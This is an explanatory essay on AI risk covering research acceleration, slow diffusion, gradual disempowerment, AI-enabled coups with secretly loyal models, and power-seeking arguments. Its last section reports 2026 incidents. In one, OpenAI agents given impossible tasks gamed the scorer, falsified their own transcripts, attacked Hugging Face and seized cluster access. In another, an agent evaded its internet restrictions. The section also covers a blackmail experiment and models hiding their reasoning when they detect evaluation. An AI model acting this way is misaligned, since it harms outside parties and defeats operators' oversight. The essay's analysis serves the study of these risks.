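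Other estimates are lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi notes that Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document from September 2026. That does not establish a doubling. A later card gave a figure of about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. This fits Naam's view that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 index points a year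 is only 17% above Epoch's 14, far from a doubling.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a far greater effect, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Even if they were right about their own work, overall progress may speed up only a little, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a computer to become free. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

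Outsiders can't check any of this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He argued that the redacted details could help others go faster, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and notes that critics question METR's independence because it needs the company's cooperation.

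The acceleration is probably real, but its size and cause remain too uncertain for a forecast. It is still large enough to matter for Anthropic's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

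### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of this determines how soon AI will transform society. They expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, at a pace set by people and institutions. They divide the process into invention, application and adoption.

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Invention produces a better language model, application turns it into a legal research tool, and adoption happens when many firms use the tool.

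A new AI model needs more work before it becomes a useful product. If a model passes a law exam, its developer still has to make sure that it cites real cases, that it protects clients' secrets and that a lawyer will notice its mistakes. Exam scores are weak evidence of whether it meets any of these requirements. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan calls the distance between models and products a "big gap".

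A firm that adopts a good product must still decide who checks the tool's work, who is liable for its mistakes, and how to charge for research that once took an hour and now takes a minute. Courts and insurers may also want a say. Electrification was slow for a similar reason. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners rebuilt them around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are most dangerous, because people there demand the most evidence before they trust a new system.

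Suppose that invention takes one year, building a dependable product takes two, and adoption takes seven. Doubling the speed of invention would shorten the ten-year total by only six months. If these hypothetical proportions are roughly right, even the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic would change the wider world slowly.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later work by the same two authors, adds that people's behaviour makes the effects of AI hard to predict from the technology alone. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had expected did not happen. The guide also distinguishes access from integration, since millions of people can open a chatbot on the day it appears but their employers may take years to reorganise work around it. In November 2026 Kapoor welcomed METR's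 more open-ended tests and told reporters he was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

### Can software spread faster than electricity?

One reply is that a company can offer a new AI model to every existing customer in an afternoon, without laying cables, and customers already own the computers they need. Maven's rapid growth at the Pentagon partly supports this. People who already use AI can also quickly use it more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 in October 2026, 62% more than a month earlier.

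But adoption is easier in these cases. OpenAI's researchers are experts using their own company's product, and the Pentagon's staff have orders to adopt AI. Even under those orders, the military's procurement and testing remain slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. Agents could connect a new system to a firm's old databases, rewrite its manuals and train its staff. This would shorten application and adoption, the slow stages in the example above. For now, agents are not very good at some of this work. According to OpenAI's figures, they completed 79% of tasks monitoring the training of models without help, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. Firms would also still face the question of who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

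A stronger reply is that some dangers do not depend on wide adoption. At an AI company, invention, application and adoption can happen in the same building within weeks. Anthropic's staff were already working with models the public had never seen. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer could have chosen to use them for that. Slow diffusion therefore protects well against gradual disempowerment, which requires institutions across society to rely on AI. It protects much less against a misaligned system that escapes from its developer, although such a system would have fewer weapons to take over if armed forces adopted AI slowly.

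### How much happens without people?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says they expect people to keep control and to spend more of their working lives supervising AI. It also says they consider superintelligence, as usually imagined, an incoherent idea. Evidence from AI research so far supports their account of control. OpenAI's specialists told the company that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training said all the key ideas did. At Anthropic, METR heard that progress came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

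However, the amount of work for people to supervise is rising fast. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday. Its agents now complete 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent all day checking on them would have about ten minutes for each hour of their work. She can still set the goal and stop the agents, so she remains in control on all three tests. But she can no longer follow most of what they do, and she is increasingly like the officer with a minute for each target. One OpenAI researcher said he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

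## Would people keep power if the state and the economy needed them less?

Rulers and employers have had to take some account of other people because they depended on them for work, taxes and obedience. A factory owner who ignores a strike loses money, and a president whose police stay at home can't enforce his orders. In gradual disempowerment, this dependence fades as machines take over the work. In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group removes it on purpose. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

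### When soldiers refuse

In March 1917 strikes and bread protests filled Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and Tsar Nicholas II ordered the city's military commander to end them. On 11 March troops fired into the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning one of the units involved, from the Volynsky regiment, refused to go out again. Its soldiers killed their commander and went to win over neighbouring regiments. By evening tens of thousands of troops had joined the revolt. Nicholas still had the legal authority to give orders, but too few people would carry them out, and on 15 March he abdicated on the advice of his generals.

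Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army went in without him. But a ruler can't be sure in advance how many people will obey, so he has a reason to keep enough of them content.

AI could weaken this check long before it replaced every soldier. Suppose an illegal plan needs 2,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. If software cuts the number needed to 20, the chance rises to 82%. American targeting cells shrank by this much between the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the recent exercises, although planning strikes abroad is very different from planning a coup. Real people also influence one another. Fear can silence a whole unit, and one mutiny can set off the next,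 as it did in Petrograd. But it is surely easier to find 20 loyal accomplices than 2,000.

### The comparison with oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. Such a government has less reason to educate future taxpayers, and it can pay its police without asking the public for money. People who worry about AI often use these states as a guide to what might happen when machines produce most of the wealth.

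The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research on oil and other natural resources in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013). He found robust evidence that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps to trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. He noted that researchers still debated whether these claims were valid.

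Oil wealth does not determine how a ruler treats his people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's record is hard to reconcile with *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, which lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

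Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the problem. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging for other established democracies. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs its people as nurses, soldiers and engineers. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, although no country has yet shown what happens when the government hardly needs that work at all.

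### A budget with fewer wages

An invented budget shows how a government's dependence on workers could change. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 20%. If labour receives a share s of national income, the fraction of tax revenue that comes from wages is:

0.3s / (0.3s + 0.2(1 − s))

| Labour's share of income | Wage tax per 100 of income | Capital tax per 100 of income | Revenue from wages |
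|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 20% | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 19 | 7% |

The formula does not include the size of the economy, so workers can grow richer while the government needs them less. If national income quadrupled while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would rise by a third, but their share of government revenue would drop from 69% to 27%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper, also finds that wages can rise in a competitive economy while labour's share falls, but it warns that democracy could be at risk if workers do not own a significant part of the capital.

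The table understates the power workers have today. If nobody comes to work, most factories and offices earn nothing, so a general strike would also wipe out much of the revenue from taxes on capital. Workers would lose that power only when machines could keep the economy running without them.

With labour's share at 5%, the government would depend mainly on the owners of capital. If a few AI companies earned much of the income, one company's threat to move abroad might worry ministers more than a large protest. Most governments are far from this position. In 2022 corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

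### How gradual disempowerment would work

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the best-known version of this fear in 2025. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes more capable than human experts in each, according to the summary in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises their argument.

In the economy, AI replaces workers first and managers later. Suppose a clothing company's buyers approve every order placed with a supplier. A competitor lets software place its orders and charges lower prices, so the company switches to software too. The buyers lose their wages and their say in what the company makes and who it buys from.

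The theory also applies to culture, where AI systems would produce most of the news, songs and arguments that people encounter, and keep many people company. The AI researcher Tom Davidson is sceptical of the overall theory, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he credits it with an important point about how cultures survive. Until now, a culture has had to keep its members alive and productive or lose out to others. If machines did the work, a movement that persuaded people to give up all their power could still thrive.

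AI systems also advise ministers, draft laws and apply them. The government becomes efficient but has little need for public participation, and its security services use AI to stop revolts before they grow.

Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in the others. People without wages struggle to fund the newspapers, parties and lawsuits that might change the law on AI. After years of hearing that human decisions are slow and unsafe, they may not want the law to change. A government that needs neither their work nor their taxes risks less by ignoring them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that people could lose control in this way even if AI always followed instructions.

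But influence in one area can also protect influence in the others. People who start with votes, savings and a free press can use the press to expose a bad law, then vote to repeal it. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why they would fail to correct the early losses. The main reason proposed is competition, because a company or country that slows down to protect people may fall behind one that does not.

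### Do votes and property depend on work?

Pensioners no longer work, but politicians court them because they vote. A legal article on AI agents, *How to Count AIs* (2026), predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If that is right, a population without jobs could vote for a tax on AI companies and live on the proceeds.

Davidson also argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax that income at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Owners could also have AI invest their money, so they would not lose out if they lacked investing skill. He admits that only a small fraction of people might own enough capital to benefit.

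Davidson therefore expects that, without misalignment, a few people would gain most of the power, rather than everyone losing it. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This casts serious doubt on the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for everyone outside the small group that keeps it.

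Somebody also has to enforce votes and property rights. Today, a worker whose savings disappear can usually earn more. Someone with no prospect of a job would have nothing to fall back on if the government stopped honouring her shares or cut her benefits. Legal authority can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how high they are or what the government spends them on.

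However, English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament before it executed him in 1649, and James II was overthrown in 1688. This suggests that people who hold power will fight to keep it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would lose it gradually without resisting.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In his view, they include the reactions that make each problem worse but not those that could slow or reverse it. People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers expect a healthy bank to fail, they can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

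He imagines one political bloc whose members earn their living from AI and another whose members have lost work or independence to it. The conflict could turn out differently from country to country. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese government could use its control of the economy to slow the spread of AI. These differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of power less likely.

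The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 supports Jedlička's view that workers will organise. It ended with a contract that limits how studios can use AI in writing scripts. But the writers won because the studios still needed them. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, were less successful. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. His examples are therefore better evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed.

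Davidson thinks society can wait to deal with much of this problem until it begins to appear. A gradual change would give people time to study it, and they would have better AI to help them respond. This is a good reason not to design every remedy now, but people would have to act while they still had enough bargaining power to win. A tax on AI companies, for example, would be easier to pass while those companies still employed many people and provided only a small part of government revenue.

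### An AI for every citizen

People might keep up with officials and companies by having AI of their own. A personal assistant could read a proposed law, explain what its user would lose and write to her representative. If everyone had one, having less time and expertise would no longer put citizens at a disadvantage.

A reply from Kulveit's research group, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, points out that governments and companies would have AI too, and could pay for better systems. Suppose you sue a large corporation. It can already hire better lawyers, but they are human, so yours may still outsmart them. If both sides relied on AI, your cheap assistant might face a system far beyond its ability. Even with systems of equal quality, the company would have an advantage, because a thousand copies working for it could share one strategy, while the assistants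 of a thousand citizens would each follow a different person's wishes.

The post still describes personal AI as worth having, but concludes that people would also need a state committed to protecting their power. One reader proposed that the government run a huge assembly in which every citizen had an equally capable AI representative. This would stop rich people from buying better representation, but the government would be running the system meant to hold it to account.

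Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might govern better and serve their wishes more effectively. He may be right that the decisions would be better. But people who could no longer overrule the system would have no remedy if it turned out to be less well aligned than they had thought.

### What has happened to jobs so far

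AI has not yet caused the broad loss of work that these arguments anticipate. The clearest warning sign concerns young people. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers. The 19% figure compares groups, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs.

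Economists dispute how much of this gap AI caused. US interest rates began rising in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software developers, who are highly exposed to AI, would have suffered from both. The Stanford team tried to account for this by comparing more and less exposed workers at the same companies. The Budget Lab at Yale, by contrast, reported in October 2025 that the mix of jobs in the US economy had not changed discernibly in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are too small a part of the workforce to change the national job mix much.

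Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show that workers in general have lost bargaining power. Better evidence would be that employers could use AI to keep operating through a long strike, or that they had stopped raising pay to keep experienced staff. The labour share of income is a poor guide on its own, because in the United States it was falling well before modern chatbots existed, and economists have offered other explanations, such as the growing market power of large companies.

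Fewer openings for beginners could still matter later. A law firm that stops hiring trainees because AI can do their research will have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years. That would make it harder for the firm to take back the work or notice the software's mistakes.

### A coup with fewer accomplices

Davidson considers a deliberate seizure of power more worrying than a gradual loss of influence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a seizure might happen. It assumes two technologies that do not exist today: AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

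The most direct way for a leader to seize power with AI is to make it openly loyal to them. Suppose an army preparing for war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Its engineers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. Later, the president orders the robots to surround parliament. Human soldiers might refuse, but the robots may follow the order.

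AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then have them build a hidden loyalty to him into the company's next model. That model would help build its successor, and so on, until the armed forces bought one that passed their safety tests but still obeyed him. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals until a certain moment. According to Forethought, today's hidden goals are basic and easy to detect, and secretly building one into a major model would be very difficult because it takes so much technical work. If AI did that work, fewer people would be able to notice.

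A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for itself. It might use the system to hack military robots, design new weapons or plan a political campaign against the courts. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive could demand access to one without the usual restrictions or monitoring.

Plotters would not need to control a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. Mature democracies have rarely faced military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be too. Robots would weaken this protection if whoever wrote their instructions decided whom they obeyed.

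### Could AI refuse an illegal order?

The obvious objection is that no country has a robot army that could hold a capital city. Slow purchasing, poor data and technical problems hold back cheap drones, and would hold back robot soldiers even more. Armed forces would also test the robots before trusting them with weapons. Forethought's scenario depends on AI speeding up weapons research enough to shorten these delays, or on a government cutting the tests short in a crisis.

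AI might even be a better safeguard than soldiers, because a robot that reliably refused illegal orders could not be bribed or pressured the way a soldier can be through threats to their family. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and having outside auditors check the models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties.

But a weapon must be able to distinguish legal orders from illegal ones. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim to be acting legally, and a clever lawyer or AI adviser could prepare a convincing justification for a coup. Commanders also have good reason to distrust a weapon that might refuse a lawful order in battle. The Pentagon made a similar argument when it rejected Anthropic's restrictions on Claude.

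Forethought also recommends using several suppliers for military AI, as the Pentagon began to do on its most secret networks during its dispute with Anthropic. This makes it harder for a hidden loyalty in one company's AI to spread through the armed forces. It does not help if all the suppliers' products obey the same disloyal commander, so Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup.

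A determined president might abolish such rules before attempting a coup. Forethought accepts this but thinks the rules would still reduce the risk, because other officials might fight to preserve them and some people would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity.

### Needing one company for protection

A company might also gain power over a government without planning a coup. Ajeya Cotra argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI can find software flaws so quickly that developers already need it to fix them in time. Auditors may come to need AI against automated fraud, and armies may come to need it against other armies' AI.

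This dependence becomes dangerous if one company's AI is far better than everyone else's, because nothing else could then reliably protect a country from it. Cotra writes that people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company trained its AI to obey the chief executive, that person would control a system that the police and the armed forces depended on.

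She proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check that they complied. The sales rule would prevent a company from keeping its best model to itself, but it could also put a dangerous hacking tool on the market. Forethought's proposal is more cautious. If public release is too risky, auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and the legislature would still get access to the model.

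The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that depending on one supplier can already cause trouble. But the government was still in the stronger position, because it could turn to Anthropic's rivals.

### Can a lead of a few months become a monopoly?

A small number of companies make the most capable models. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. But Cotra writes that the three have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Companies such as DeepSeek also publish models that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by about three months on average.

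This is strong evidence against a monopoly today. If one company tried to exploit its position, customers could switch to a rival, and a government could defend itself with a model almost as good.

A lead of a few months would matter more if AI greatly accelerated research. At the pace measured since 2023, the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 131 days, so a company three months ahead would have a horizon about 1.6 times as long as its rival's. If everyone's progress became ten times faster, the same lead would equal 30 months of progress at the earlier pace, and the leader's horizon would be about 125 times as long. With the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, the leader's horizon would be only 2.5 times as long.

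The calculation assumes that a rival stays three months behind. The rival might catch up by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff, or fall further behind if it could not afford enough computers. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading companies, and warns that a government might merge them into one national project for security reasons. That could create a monopoly even if no company had a large lead.

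Cotra acknowledges that trying to prevent a monopoly by keeping several companies level could increase the risk of misalignment, because close rivals have less time to make their systems safe.

### Who would enforce the law?

Most of the protections discussed here need people to carry them out. A court can order a company to pay tax or share its model, but somebody has to seize the money or open the data centre. An election can remove a president only if officials count the votes honestly and the security forces accept the result. The most important premise is therefore that AI could replace the people who can now limit a ruler by refusing to obey.

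If a ruler still needed human officials and soldiers, citizens without jobs would keep some protection. Eibl and Hertog's explanation of welfare in oil states suggests that a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still spend money on them if he fears a revolt. If machines could put down any revolt, high wages would be little protection, because the ruler could take the money away. Whether the ruler needs officials and soldiers matters less in Kulveit's version of the argument, in which people might hand over power willingly. But people could reverse that choice much more easily if human officials and soldiers could still carry out their decision.

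The state and the economy still need people today. People approve strikes and pilot drones, and no government can police a city with robots alone. But rulers also rely on office workers to compile lists of opponents, read private messages and freeze bank accounts, and AI could take over that work well before it could patrol a street.

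## Do AI systems already act against their operators' wishes?

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly took actions that their operators had ruled out, and in the most serious case hundreds of them attacked another company. An AI takeover would require such disobedience, unlike a coup by people using obedient machines. Researchers disagree about whether these incidents were early power-seeking or the predictable result of giving agents impossible tasks and leaving them unsupervised.

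### Why a capable system might seek power

Bostrom's paper-clip machine illustrates a more general argument that capable AI would seek power. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win a lawsuit have different goals, but both would get further with more money, computing power and information, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. A capable system would therefore have reason to gather resources and avoid interference whatever its goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same means.

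Goals that seem compatible can clash when they require the same limited resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people become rivals if their projects need the same limited supply of energy.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, set out the argument to look for holes in it. One is that it assumes a system that always picks whatever best serves its goal. No real system can do this, because it would take an impossible amount of computation. A thermostat keeps a room warm but will never try to raise money for better insulation, and Grace thinks many useful AI systems could be closer to the thermostat. A household robot might keep a house tidy by following a vast number of rules for different situations, without ever searching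 for new ways to make it tidier. Businesses might even prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace also questions how far an AI's values would be from ours. People already disagree about what matters, and most can live with a future that others help to shape, so an AI's values would need to be close enough to human ones, not identical. Some writers had argued that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write a list from memory, as a child might draw a face without a nose, but software that has learned from thousands of photographs almost never leaves out the nose. She accepts, however, that the gap could be large if training produced a system that only pretended to share its developers'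 values until it was free to act on its own.

Her third objection is that an AI with short-term goals would gain nothing from a long campaign to take over the world. In the same way, a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game has no reason to save money for better coaching.

One of these objections has weakened. Grace suggested that customers might mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as a picture, without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies now compete to sell agents that pursue a goal for hours or days, so the market offers less protection than she thought it might. Her objections about values and short-term goals are still unresolved, and the incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to the one about short-term goals.

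### When would it pay to try?

Even a system that would benefit from power might do better by cooperating. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the usual argument assumes AI could take over very easily. If success is uncertain, the system has to weigh the possible gain against the consequences of failing and what it would achieve by cooperating.

We can write this as a simple condition. Let S be the value of a successful attempt, judged by the system's own goal, F the value of a failed one, and B the value of behaving. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, which is more than B only if:

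p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Suppose that success is worth 100, behaving (B) is worth 60 and failure (F) is worth nothing. The system should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its operators let it achieve more by behaving, so that B rises to 90, it needs a chance above 90%. But if failure has few consequences, because nobody is likely to notice or respond, F might be 50. With B at 60, any chance above 20% would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why reliable detection can deter a system that nobody has managed to align perfectly.

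Developers can also train a system to avoid lying or causing harm. This helps most when the system has only a few ways to gain power and all of them involve lying or causing harm. A system with many options may find one that its training did not cover. Carlsmith's point is therefore reassuring about capable systems that would probably fail, but much less so about a system that would almost certainly succeed. It is also less reassuring about smaller offences, such as cheating in a test, where an AI agent may have very little to lose.

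### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Its descriptions of what an agent believed or wanted are mostly summaries of that written reasoning.

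On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Each had to break into a practice program through one designated flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. But the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the designated flaw doesn't let anyone in.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. More than 50 agents were posting within hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said the agents took four hours to find and confirm a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the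 test and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had got each answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They tried to replace the practice programs with easier ones, find out how the scoring worked and falsify the transcripts of their own actions. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. On 11 July some agents found a way into Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack.

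The agents seem to have wanted to understand the scoring. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. All but three showed interest in getting information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive of about 60. Roughly 30 others were mainly looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents tried to do so.

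Carlsmith's condition helps explain this. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it behaved, so behaving (B) was worth no more than being caught (F), and any chance of success made cheating worthwhile. The agents' behavior also shows a limit to Grace's point about short-term goals, because they were trying to pass a test that would end within days, yet they sought stolen access, allies and control over their own records.

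### Who noticed, and when?

OpenAI had a warning before the attack. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal system, and a security investigation began the next day. On 6 July the company replaced the system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Agents had been using such boards during training since May.

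Most of the leading agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's admission that agents also gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" inside the company between 13 and 19 July.

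On the three tests of control, people could still stop the agents, and the agents could not get back in once Hugging Face revoked their access. But operators can overrule only what they notice, and for most of a week the agents chose what to do while the people who could have stopped them were unaware of the problem.

The numbers of messages and agents are firmer than the figures on motives, because they come from data that the investigators could count. To study motives, the three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it and had little time to check the results. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The other 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. OpenAI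 could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say that it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### The other incidents of 2026

Other companies besides OpenAI have been affected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and it reported a fourth case in September. These cases are weaker evidence that agents knowingly ignore limits, because an agent in such a test may attack a real company after mistaking it for part of the exercise. Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too.

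Lists of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because they leave out the runs where nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 122 test runs and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them (about 8%), with 19 such actions in total. The runs were tests of hacking skill, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in other work, such as booking flights.

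After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, but the response was still slow for software that can take thousands of actions in that time.

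### Can tests catch bad conduct in advance?

In an experiment published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left few ways other than blackmail to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same.

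The result shows that a model under pressure can choose to harm someone without being told to, but not how often this would happen in a real office, where an assistant would seldom face such a contrived choice. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this test. That may be real progress, but the experiment is now so famous that a new model might recognise it.

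OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, tried to train such behaviour away. They measured covert actions, which Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. For example, an agent might claim to have finished work it never did. The researchers taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of principles, including one against covert actions, and reason about them before acting. According to BrainAI Pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

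A thirtyfold reduction is impressive, but some of the remaining failures were serious. Even a low rate produces many failures when a company runs huge numbers of agents. At 0.4%, 50,000 runs would produce about 200 covert actions. The July attack shows why even a few matter, since a single agent started the message board that 1,200 ended up using. The researchers also warned that training may have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

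This problem has grown with newer models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits its users set. But Transformer reports that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This makes its good test results less informative.

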